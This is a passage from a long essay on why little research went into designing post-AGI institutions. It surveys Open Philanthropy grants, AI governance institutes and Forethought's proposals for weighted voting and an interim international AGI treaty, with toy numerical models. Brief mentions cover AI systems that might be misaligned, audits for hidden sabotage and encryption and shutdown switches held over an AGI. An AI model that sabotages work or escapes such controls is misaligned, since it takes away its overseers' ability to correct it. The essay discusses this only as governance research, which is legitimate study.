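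Agreements can allow for later revision. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would prove. Interim arrangements, like the one that first governed the satellite organisation Intelsat, use time limits in a similar way. But a party that has grown much stronger by the review date can demand better terms, and both sides may race to gain that advantage. Forethought also considers capping the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting a later AI model void a deal that was unwise given what people knew when they made it.

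### When early preparation is worth it

A simple model shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. Let p be the chance that people have to choose an institution before better knowledge and AI advice arrive. If they do, preparation brings a gain of G. If the choice comes later, the early work is no help, and it does an expected harm of L, because people may by then be stuck with a design they could have improved on by waiting. The value of preparing is

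pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L).

The table applies this to three kinds of preparation, with invented values for G and L.

| What people prepare | G | L | Worth doing if p is above | Value at p = 10% | Value at p = 50% | Value at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent treaty | 60 | 90 | 60% | −75 | −15 | 45 |
| A treaty that expires after 20 years | 50 | 25 | 33% | −17.5 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
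| Draft charters, and people who know them well | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1.1 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

Anyone who thinks an early choice has a 10% chance of being right should sign nothing, but can still support drafting treaties. At 50%, the temporary treaty is the best option, and at 90%, the permanent one is slightly better. The argument for waiting is therefore strong against binding commitments but weak against drafts, because a bad draft is easy to throw away.

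A positive value is not enough to justify the work, because the same people could be doing something else. If they could produce 5 units by studying current regulation, the drafts are the better choice only when p is above about 29%.

That assumes somebody will read the drafts. If they have a one in ten chance of reaching a person with power, both G and L fall to a tenth. The 5% threshold doesn't change, but the value of the drafts at p = 50% falls from 9.5 to 0.95. Even if an early choice were certain, they would be worth only 2, and the researchers should study regulation instead. Two people in 2018 could therefore have agreed that the choice would probably come early but disagreed about whether to write charters, because only one of them expected a Nunn or a Lugar to ask for one.

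## What funders and institutes supported from about 2020

One possible explanation for why so few people wrote charters from about 2020 is that money and staff moved towards research that governments could use straight away. Open Philanthropy funded much of the field, so its records can be used to test this explanation.

### The grant record, 2015 to 2020

In his 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that the organisation had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He guessed that more than 90% of the grant went to governance work in 22 cases, between 35% and 90% in four, and less than 35% in the other 11. The table sorts all 37 by recipient.

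| Recipients | 2015–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and security organisations, such as the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center and RAND | 3 | 12 |
| Research groups and academics, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, UCLA and AI Impacts | 8 | 4 |
| Career advice and scholarships | 1 | 3 |
| Others (the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation) | 6 | 0 |
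| Total | 18 | 19 |

The explanation is right that the growth went to policy and security organisations, which received 3 of the first 18 grants and 12 of the next 19. It is less accurate in suggesting that this growth replaced research funding. Research groups averaged two grants a year throughout, with eight in the first four years and four in the next two. Judging by the number of grants, Open Philanthropy added policy work without taking money from research.

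According to the grants directory Granted AI, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the American government. The other policy grants whose size is known were much smaller. According to Longterm Wiki, the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, received $400,000 for a seminar series, and a security centre at Stanford received $67,000 to plan projects on AI accidents and technology competition.

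Eleven of the 12 research grants could plausibly have supported work on long-run institutions. The twelfth went to MIT for Neil Thompson, who studies trends in computing. Governance was a minor part of four of the 11. Three of those four were general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which also worked on AI safety and pandemics. Two more of the 11 went to AI Impacts, a small research group. One of these was $100,000 over two years for what Open Philanthropy called strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI.

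The other five grants were almost entirely for governance. Dafoe received $299,320 through Yale in 2017 and about $430,000 through Oxford in 2018, both for research on the global politics of advanced AI. The economist Robin Hanson received $277,435 to analyse how AI might develop (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*). The largest grant, $1,536,222, went to two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*). The fifth went to the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe directed. The four with known amounts total about $2.5 million, and CSET alone received more than 20 times that. Including the general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute would narrow the gap, but only a minor share of that money was for governance.

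None of the five had institutional design as its stated purpose, but most allowed work on it. Parson and Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to do academic research and publish papers on the governance of advanced AI. Under those terms, a fellow could have spent the three years studying voting rules for an AGI project.

The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) describes a $276,000 grant that Dafoe had held some years earlier, while he was at Yale. It begins with the case for ideal governance, stating that safe and beneficial AGI will require "institutions that do not yet exist" and that the need to design them had inspired very little academic work. It then proposes four lines of research, on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements, and properties of AI that might shape how states approach it. Verification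 comes closest to design, since a treaty is of little use if nobody can check compliance. But Dafoe had decided to study the conditions for new institutions first, and none of the four lines of research would have produced a design for one.

That was probably the right order in 2018, because a design depends heavily on those conditions. But a grant intended for the foundations of ideal governance could run out before anyone worked on the institutions.

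### What Open Philanthropy was looking for

Muehlhauser described four priorities in the 2020 review. The first was research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, and ideal governance would have fitted here. The second was research and advocacy for the few goals the organisation had already settled on, such as better methods for ensuring that an advanced system works as intended. The third was building the field through scholarships and career advice. The fourth was training and advice for governments and companies.

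Muehlhauser also said that few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI, for reasons he found understandable. The issues were speculative and beyond most organisations' planning horizons, and they might be intractable until later or impossible to forecast even roughly. These reasons apply even more strongly to the institutions that would follow transformative AI. He expected much of the work he funded to concern "more immediate, tractable issues", so long as it had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. This mild preference is the closest Open Philanthropy's published record comes to a preference against ideal governance.

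A year later, Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good funding opportunities in the area to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He blamed uncertainty about goals, the difficulty of defining projects for outsiders, and a lack of people. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were longtermists, meaning that they gave priority to the very long-run future. He based this on about 6,500 active members of the effective altruism movement and a survey in which 40% put the long-term future first, which gives 2,600. Far fewer had the skills for AI governance. As a result, the vast majority of his grants supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists.

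This matters more for ideal governance than for other work. Somebody who has never thought about transformative AI can write an excellent report on chip manufacturing that Open Philanthropy can use. Such a person seems much less likely to propose a study of constitutions after AGI. Funding outsiders was a sensible response to the shortage, but it also meant funding the subjects that outsiders already studied.

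### Four institutes

CSET opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence community's research agency. It aimed to give government and the media nonpartisan technical analysis of emerging technologies and security, starting with AI. Muehlhauser counted its reports on semiconductor supply chains among the research since 2015 that had most informed his thinking. His other choices were work on when advanced AI might arrive and how it might affect economic growth, and Hanson's *The Age of Em*. None of these works designs an institution. Hanson's book describes a long-run society in detail, but as a forecast of what competition would produce.

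GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, and some of its early work was close to ideal governance. In 2020 its researchers proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. This was a contractual version of Dafoe's early commitment to share future wealth. In 2021 the group left Oxford and became an independent non-profit, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind.

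GovAI has since become more closely involved with policy. In its annual report for 2024, it said it was proud of the alumni who had taken jobs in governments, AI companies and civil society. It planned to tailor a larger share of its work to American policymakers and to set up new teams on threat assessment and risk management. Markus Anderljung, who leads its research, worked on secondment at the UK Cabinet Office and became a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. The institute's analysis from 2025 and 2026 covers subjects such as whether coding agents could help people build harmful biological tools, and what governments should do about the infrastructure for AI agents. GovAI still addresses some questions about the long run. It has published a report on how countries might share the benefits of AI, which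 observes that basic questions about motives, mechanisms and feasibility remain unexplored.

The Legal Priorities Project narrowed its subject and moved closer to policy. It was founded to study how law could protect future generations, and its research agenda treated AI as one area alongside others that included biotechnology and institutional design. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $75,000 for a summer fellowship on law and AI (Longterm Wiki, *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship*). Soon afterwards it became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). In a typical memorandum, LawAI examines which existing American laws could support oversight of the most capable models. It ranks the options, which include the Defense Production Act, export controls and conditions on federal funding, by likely usefulness. An official could act on that memorandum within weeks.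 LawAI also continued to survey the wider field, publishing a broad literature review by Maas.

The Future of Humanity Institute had the most freedom to work on distant questions, but it closed for administrative reasons, not for lack of money. By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute shut on 16 April 2024. Open Philanthropy had renewed its support in 2020 and had earlier given $939,263 for doctoral positions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. Because of the freeze, the institute couldn't replace staff who left, including GovAI's. Any explanation of the neglect of ideal governance that rests on funders' priorities must also account for these administrative limits on the institute best suited to the work.

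### Later lists of research questions

Lists of suggested projects also show what institutes wanted people to work on. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected 18 ideas from people at GovAI, including four about computing power. Three years later, Anderljung and Moritz von Knebel collected 78. A summary of their collection, *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, sorts them under eight headings: activism, the military, market structure, corporate governance, economic growth, regulation, computing power and other technical matters, and biology.

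Neither list has a heading for ideal governance. The table shows which of the 24 examples in the summary for 2024 are closest to the main subjects of ideal governance.

| Subject in the 2018 agenda | Nearest idea in 2021 | Nearest idea in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What different groups want from AI | Common "memes" about AI in different communities | None among the examples |
| Sharing the wealth | Safety nets that expand automatically as labour's share of income falls | Who will absorb the economic value AI produces |
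| Who should hold power over AI | How government intervention and corporate self-governance relate | Likelihood and implications of nationalising AI; international coordination |

The wording has changed along with the subjects. Dafoe asked what people would want to build if they could cooperate. Most of the later entries are about what is likely to happen, what companies are doing, or how an existing tool such as auditing or liability could apply to AI. Korinek's 2021 contribution is a partial exception. He asked how AI developers could ensure that their inventions lead to shared prosperity, and whether governments could put reforms of the safety net "on auto-pilot", so that benefits rise when the economy grows or when labour's share of income falls. This automatic adjustment is a small piece of institutional design that would work regardless of when AGI arrived.

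The 2021 ideas also come with methods, which most of Dafoe's questions lacked, and at least two are specific enough that a student could start right away. The historian Waqar Zaidi suggested studying how much American nuclear strategists influenced policy between 1945 and the end of the 1950s, and noted that published sources would be almost enough. Toby Shevlane suggested interviewing the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, about why they first required authors to discuss the wider effects of their research and then loosened the requirement.

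These later lists were collections of spare project ideas, so they shouldn't be read as a verdict on ideal governance. Dafoe, by contrast, wrote the 2018 agenda to introduce researchers to the whole space of important problems. Anderljung and Carlier meant their list mainly for junior researchers, made no strong claim that the ideas were top priorities, and directed readers to Dafoe's agenda for more. Von Knebel and Anderljung, in an introduction quoted in *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety*, explained that many researchers had more ideas than time. A question that nobody knows how to begin is unlikely to appear on such a list, even if people think it is important.

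Other lists from the period show the same shift, with exceptions. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, including Anderljung and others from GovAI, looked for technical work that would help people govern AI. They reasoned that policymakers often lack the information to tell when they should intervene and the tools to make an intervention work. Watermarks on AI-generated content, for instance, became popular with policymakers before anyone knew whether they would work. Barnard and Robertson, however, included governance after transformative AI among their themes in *AI governance and strategy*, alongside regulation, computing power and China.

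### Careers and papers

Even a funder with no preference among topics would have received few proposals on ideal governance, because the people who might have written them had reasons to work on something else.

Open Philanthropy directed its career support mostly towards government. It offered scholarships for pursuing or exploring careers in AI policy, and a technology policy fellowship for people unsure which route would suit them. Finding and empowering influential experts was a "key component" of its grantmaking strategy on AI policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*. There were guides to working in Congress or the European institutions. Muehlhauser wished there were similar guides to influential work outside government and think tanks, but had none to recommend.

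His own advice in 2021 was to build credibility over many years of service and be ready when the important decisions would be made. He was more cautious about research into long-run strategy. Several people, himself included, had tried it, and he wasn't sure that the field understood much more than it had a few years earlier. He thought most people who still wanted to try should either answer a narrow question already identified by someone with broad experience, or first get that experience themselves by studying many subjects, talking at length with experienced people, and working in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both.

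This is good advice for avoiding naive work. But someone who followed it from the start of a career in 2021 would barely have started on the large questions before the mid-2020s, and by then would have had to leave a well-paid speciality to pursue them. The advice also relies on experienced people to suggest narrow questions, and there were almost no such people in ideal governance.

Academic incentives work in a similar way. Suppose a fellow has three years and can attempt one project a year. If each project on current regulation has a 70% chance of leading to a published paper, the chance of leaving with no paper is 0.3³, or about 3%. If each project on post-AGI institutions has a 30% chance, the chance of leaving with no paper is 0.7³, or about 34%. A fellow who needs another job afterwards may well choose regulation, even if they believe post-AGI institutions matter more. The two fellowships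 at UCLA carried this risk, despite their open terms.

Academic journals do publish some long-run theory, such as MacInnes and colleagues' model of competition between societies. But that model appeared six years after the agenda, and it addresses a recognised kind of question in international relations. A draft constitution for an AGI project has no obvious journal, because it doesn't test a hypothesis or interpret existing law.

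Published work is also an imperfect measure of what people thought about. In *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of that work was unpublished. Some private memos on ideal institutions probably exist. They could have informed a few colleagues, but they could not attract critics or newcomers, so they did little to build a field.

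### Whether anyone turned the subject down

No public document appears to record a funder refusing a proposal for research on ideal governance. Funders rarely publish their rejections, so this is only weak evidence that there were none, but it does mean nobody can show from the public record that funders decided against the subject.

There is better evidence that proposals were lacking. Muehlhauser had money he could not find grants for. He wrote in the 2020 review that annual spending varied greatly with staff time and with which opportunities were available and discovered. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in the early years Open Philanthropy gave its grantees substantial flexibility and deliberately supported people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies. A funder with that attitude and a surplus would probably have paid for a competent study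 of post-AGI constitutions if somebody had proposed one. A later forum post, *possible directions in ai ideal governance research*, listed as an open question why there had been so little work on the subject.

Funders still had some responsibility for the shortage. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team issued its first request for proposals only in 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Before that, somebody with an unusual idea usually had to know a grantmaker or attract one's attention. Scholars of constitutions, whom Dafoe had hoped to recruit, were unlikely to do either. Meanwhile, the scholarships, seminars and fellowships were training people for policy work, and those people naturally proposed policy projects. The lack of applicants in 2023 therefore resulted partly from what funders had chosen to support in 2019 and 2020, even if none of them had ideal governance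 in mind.

According to Berger, Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, where tractable means that a funder has clear opportunities to support progress. These criteria did not settle whether to fund ideal governance, which is very neglected and, if AGI is near, very important, but not very tractable. Neglect also keeps a subject intractable, because nobody has developed its methods, so a funder that waits for clear opportunities may wait a long time. Open Philanthropy had already faced this problem in AI safety. There were few obvious things to fund when it entered that field in 2015, so it paid for academic research and new institutions until there were more. It could have done the same for ideal governance on a much smaller scale. Two fellows for three years had cost about $1.5 million at UCLA, less than 3% of the grant to CSET.

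In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the approach it carried into 2026 concentrates on the gravest risks: extreme misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and changes too fast for institutions to handle. Its grants fall under three headings. "Visibility" means knowing what AI systems can do, and includes tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasts and strategic analysis. "Safeguards" covers technical methods and policy, and "capacity" covers people and organisations. Technical funding is now much larger. The organisation spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, and later offered $40 million in a request for proposals on technical safety.

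Forecasts of earlier AGI have probably reinforced these priorities. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which seemed bold then. By the time Berger and Oehlsen wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was June 2033. A funder who expects AGI that soon has more reason to want good institutions ready, but also more reason to spend the next dollar on avoiding a catastrophe.

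The safeguards heading includes research into possible international institutions and ways for countries to coordinate. Research on a body that could inspect data centres or halt a dangerous project would fit there easily. Research on how people should share power and wealth once the immediate danger has passed is harder to place. An applicant could present it as strategic analysis, but would have to explain how it reduces one of the catastrophic risks that Coefficient Giving prioritises.

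## Attempts since 2022 to make the questions manageable

Researchers who wanted to study how people should share power after AGI had little earlier work to build on. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Karnofsky (2022) asked readers to point him to a literature on designing institutions, because he knew of little beyond research on voting methods. He was helping to run Open Philanthropy at the time, so he would probably have heard of such a literature if it existed. Since then, he and several others have tried to make the subject manageable by asking narrower or more practical questions.

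### Designing governance from scratch

Karnofsky asked what rules a company, a club or a country should adopt if it could start from nothing. The question doesn't depend on AGI, and the heads of more than three organisations had already told him they were struggling to choose a structure. His example is an AI company that might produce an ordinary product or change the world. Ordinary shareholder control would leave world-changing decisions to investors. A non-profit board would make it hard to raise money, and such boards are often not very accountable to anyone. Founders who keep a majority of the votes are close to dictators, and giving everyone on earth a vote is impractical for a small company. Karnofsky had no expert to send these leaders to. He saw organisations choose something mostly conventional and hope to fix it later, although a structure gets harder to change as more people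 acquire a stake in it.

He wanted three kinds of study: new ideas, theory in the style of economics, and qualitative evidence. Some scattered ideas already existed. One is sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lot. For example, 1,000 randomly chosen Americans could spend several months studying the candidates for president and then vote on everyone's behalf. Another is a soft term limit, under which politicians need a larger majority each time they run for re-election.

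The theory would work out which structure is best under given assumptions about the voters. Karnofsky wondered when a country would want one, two or ten chambers of parliament, and whether 100 senators are better than 500 or 15. A simple model shows that such questions can have answers. If members vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a chamber of 15 is right about 79% of the time, and in a chamber of 101 about 98%. But members of a large chamber may study the question less, since each vote matters less. If their accuracy falls to 52%, the majority in the chamber of 101 is right only about 66% of the time, and the small chamber is better.

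Karnofsky wanted evidence of what had gone wrong or right when companies, co-operatives and shared houses tried unusual structures. He expected this to be tricky because habits and personalities can make the same formal rules work differently. There may also be few cases to study. A professional investor who had sat on the boards of three companies and four charities replied that companies mostly hadn't tried unusual structures because the law doesn't allow them. Other readers suggested online organisations that run on blockchains, which experiment with voting rules and make their decisions public.

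One idea in the essay, "proportional chances voting", addresses the disagreement about values that had made it so hard to rank charters. A lottery decides the outcome, and a group with 80% of the votes has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose 80 members of a parliament want A and the other 20 want B, and each option is worth 10 to its supporters and nothing to the other side. A compromise, C, is worth 9 to the majority and 5 to the minority. Under majority rule, the 80 choose A and have no reason to bargain. Under the lottery, if both sides vote for their favourite, the majority can expect 8 and the minority 2, so both do better by agreeing on C.

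Karnofsky noticed that the losers might ask for another vote. With three draws, the 20 members would have a 49% chance of winning at least once. A reader suggested having a separate body schedule the votes, or holding them at fixed times. This question is small enough for a researcher to settle with a model or an afternoon's experiment.

Karnofsky wrote that he would return to the subject whether or not readers found anything, but no follow-up seems to have appeared. People were waiting for an answer to his version of the question, and much of it could be studied with known methods, but somebody still needed to make a career of it. Evidence from co-operatives would also be more useful to an AI company choosing a board than to the designers of an authority that could halt any AI project in the world.

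### Forethought and the idea of a waystation

Forethought started work in mid-2024 under MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Its launch announcement described it as a small group that would work on large questions about superintelligence without regard to what was then politically acceptable. It wrote mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. Two wealthy donors had given it enough money to last until about March 2026, and it wanted another $1–2 million.

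Forethought went on to raise $5.2 million in 12 months, according to its fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition*. Neel Nanda, who gave it a grant through the funding site Manifund, wrote that Open Philanthropy had endorsed Forethought but could not fund it directly. Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year, so by then at least one organisation had the money and freedom to study ideal governance.

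Its agenda included the question of what a desirable "viatopia" would look like. MacAskill explained the term in a January 2026 essay, the first of a series according to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a waystation, a society on course for a very good future even if nobody in it yet knows what that future should be. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to see the terrain.

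MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the perfect society is and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look appalling to later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a long-term picture. MacAskill thinks this second approach would fail during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems would arrive together and people would have to choose among them. They might have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for better decisions.

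Aiming for a waystation makes the question easier in one way, because people with different ideals may want the same things from it. MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things people want whatever their other goals, and applies it to whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

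The list is more useful for spotting a bad society than for choosing between two promising ones. Some items also conflict. MacAskill wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but he wants the institutions of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A constitution that is hard to amend would make those institutions more stable, but it would also make some futures harder to reach. Someone still has to work out how hard it should be to amend, which is the kind of question Dafoe asked in his 2018 agenda.

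### Whether anyone could measure a viatopia

MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. An "outcome" is the entire history of a society, so how people reach a state can count as well as the state itself. The best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

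Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it is a viatopia. A society certain to get a future worth 45 is not. If the first society instead had a 35% chance of a worthless future and a 5% chance of a tyranny worth −100, its expected value would fall to 54 − 5 = 49, and it would no longer qualify.

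To apply the definition, an observer would need a list of possible histories, with a probability and a score for each. Researchers who tried to use methods for deep uncertainty lacked almost the same things. The benchmark is especially hard to estimate because only one future in 10,000, weighted by probability, would be better than it. If the observer raised the benchmark's value from 100 to 120, the first society's score of 54 would fall from 54% to 45% of the benchmark, and the society would lose its status because of a revised opinion about an extremely unlikely future.

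Nobody could check the observer's estimates afterwards either, because only one history will happen and it may take millions of years to unfold. Forecasters of benchmark scores and revenue, by contrast, have been able to learn from their mistakes.

People who agree on what a good society is may disagree about whether the present one is already a viatopia. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes three ways in which the world could reach a near-best future without much further effort. Most people might come to see what is best and want it, a few might do so and get most of what they want by trading with the rest, or near-best futures might be easy to reach. Someone who thinks these routes are very likely to work, and that extinction is not very likely, should conclude that today's society is already a viatopia. MacAskill is much less optimistic about these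 routes, so he thinks a lot of work remains.

So the definition can't be used as a measurement, but the concept can still be useful. People often judge that a student is well prepared for life without assigning a value to every life the student might lead. The definition also makes clear that a viatopia may carry a substantial risk of failure, which a reader might not expect from the word. But a researcher comparing two charters would have to rely on the list of goods and conditions, and judge how much each one matters.

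MacAskill promised that later essays would discuss what a viatopia might look like in practice. Forethought's list of his articles up to late June 2026 has no sequel with "viatopia" in the title, though it includes related essays on the character of AI systems and on moral goods that benefit everyone.

### Votes in a project that might rule the world

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considered what would happen if the first project to build AGI gradually became a world government, a more specific problem that is close to the veto question from Dafoe's agenda. Somebody has to decide what the AGI should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. AGI might then set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. If the explosion were fast and concentrated enough, the project could soon run nearly the whole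 economy and disarm every other power, and its board's voting rules would in effect be a constitution for the world.

This makes the question more manageable because a designer only needs to consider the case of a single dominant project, rather than every combination of developers, speeds and kinds of AI. MacAskill and Hadshar say that their recommendations are conditional and weakly held. They argue that the possibility of a world government makes certain features more desirable, but they don't claim that those features are best overall.

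The strength of the case depends on how likely a large intelligence explosion is, and there is little evidence about that. A reader of the fundraising page pointed out that one of Forethought's estimates, for how much computer vision software improves in return for more research, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. In the model, an explosion occurs at the top of that range but not at the bottom.

MacAskill and Hadshar want a project run by several democracies, mainly to reduce the risk of autocracy. In a very simplified model, they suppose that each democracy's leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize control of the project. If all n leaders have to agree before they can do this, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% with four countries.

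This assumes that the leaders are independent of one another, but authoritarian politics can spread across borders. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an authoritarian wave in which each leader has an 80% chance of wanting to seize control. If each leader's overall chance is still 20%, their chance outside a wave must be about 17%. The chance that all four want to seize control is then 2.1%, about 13 times as high as in the original model. A coalition still looks much safer than a single country, but its members should probably not all be exposed to the same political trends.

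The most original part of the note is about how the countries should vote. A country could gain votes by copying AI voters, but it could also increase its population with artificial wombs and robots that raise the children, so excluding digital minds would not entirely solve the problem.

The table applies three voting rules to an invented project with three member countries. The large country has 300 million people, the medium one 150 million and the small one 50 million. The small country then doubles its population every month for four months and reaches 800 million.

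| Rule | Small country's votes at the start | After four months | Voting power of one resident there, compared with one in the large country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 10% | 64% | Equal throughout |
| One country, one vote | 33% | 33% | 6 times as much at first, then three eighths |
| Fixed weights, based on population at the start | 10% | 10% | Equal at first, then one sixteenth |

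Under one person, one vote, the small country could take over the project in four months. One country, one vote would prevent this but give the small country's residents far too much power at the start. MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that, worldwide, around 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would be unlikely to accept this.

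MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer fixed and weighted votes. Fixed weights stop a country from gaining power by growing, but they also ignore growth that nobody engineered for political reasons. In the example, 64% of the project's people end up with 10% of the votes. They acknowledge this tension but don't resolve it.

As a compromise, the members could adjust the weights at regular reviews but limit how far they can move each time. If the small country could gain at most two percentage points per review, it would need 21 reviews to get from 10% to a majority. That would take 210 years with one review per decade, or 21 years with annual reviews. The members would still have to decide who counts as a person, and a fast-growing country would want frequent reviews. But a researcher could study the effects of such limits without knowing when AGI will arrive.

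A commenter on Karnofsky's essay had raised the same problem in April 2022, and noted that companies avoid it by giving votes to shares instead of people. Fixing the weights between countries does not prevent the problem inside a country. A reader of the 2026 note objected that a faction able to multiply its own members could win control of a democracy and, with it, that country's fixed votes in the project.

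### Temporary rules on the model of Intelsat

MacAskill and Hadshar call the ideal design of a world government "a very hard question". They recommend an explicitly temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, when they will have had more time to think and will have AGI to help.

Karnofsky had suggested something similar for organisations in general. At fixed intervals, members would choose a new constitution from the ten proposals with the most signatures, unless a large majority voted to skip the process. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill traces the idea to Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years, which happens to be how long national constitutions have been expected to last in practice. MacAskill thinks calendar time is the most natural limit, but says a law could also expire after a certain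 amount of computation.

His main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it began in the 1960s under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes but required larger majorities for important decisions. The promise to renegotiate the interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Talks on the permanent agreements began that year, and the agreements took effect in 1973.

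Intelsat shows that countries can set up a body quickly under unequal terms and later replace those terms. But the interim rules lasted about nine years, and countries spent four of those years negotiating the replacement. If AGI caused the economy to double every year, it would be 512 times as large after nine years. By then, whoever controlled the project might have no need to renegotiate.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a detailed proposal, with a draft treaty in plain English. Few other attempts to work out ideal governance are this detailed. MacAskill writes that he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics but wants readers to have something concrete to criticise.

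The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The treaty would reserve 10% of the shares for all countries that agree not to train leading models of their own, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AGI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

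The proposal is specific enough to test with arithmetic. On major decisions, the United States would face a real constraint, because it would need about 14.7 percentage points on top of its own 52. Without support from any other country, it would have to win over nearly all of its eight partners, who have 15 points altogether.

However, companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If they bought the entire 23% and the votes attached to those shares lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds threshold alone. The only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to agree. A drafter could easily close this gap by fixing the American share at 52% of the votes that count.

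MacAskill also tries to make the rules enforceable against the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted AGI, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill doesn't know whether the encryption is technically feasible. These measures address the problem that formal rights have no effect if a powerful member ignores them, though they might not stop a country that could rebuild the system by itself.

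The rules would expire five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill defines AGI here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If it was unclear when AI had reached that point, an expert committee would decide. A country that benefited from the interim rules would have a reason to want sceptics on the committee.

Both notes open with a warning that the author does not currently plan to continue this research. The same warning appears in most of the seven pieces in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which also covers the founding of the United Nations, the voting rules of existing organisations, and a convention that would pause AI development for a month once AI crossed a certain threshold. Forethought published the pieces as unfinished work and doesn't give a reason for stopping.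 It had produced a treaty that others could criticise and improve, but no other team was ready to take it over, so the remaining obstacle was at least partly a shortage of people.

### Asking AI to design the institutions

Two months later, in March 2026, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse asked what organisations people could start immediately. Their *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, published by Forethought, describes eight projects, roughly in order of how promising they seemed. They include independent tests of AI systems' character, audits for hidden sabotage, a broker for deals with AI systems that might be misaligned, and a union-like coalition of machine-learning researchers.

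None of the eight projects would design post-AGI institutions. The closest is a think tank on space, which would work on rules before a country or company could gain lasting dominance by seizing resources beyond Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest sharing the solar system's resources among everyone alive, reserving some for future generations, and banning travel to other stars until people know how to govern it or until a date such as 2100. Forethought was already running a six-month fellowship on space governance, with three full-time scholars. MacAskill and Moorhouse were less confident in this project than in the others because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion.

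The second project on the list, "automated macrostrategy", would have AI systems research the largest strategic and philosophical questions, including governance questions such as how to design rights and institutions for digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think having this ability even three to six months sooner could matter enormously, and that funders should be ready to spend well over $100 million on running the systems.

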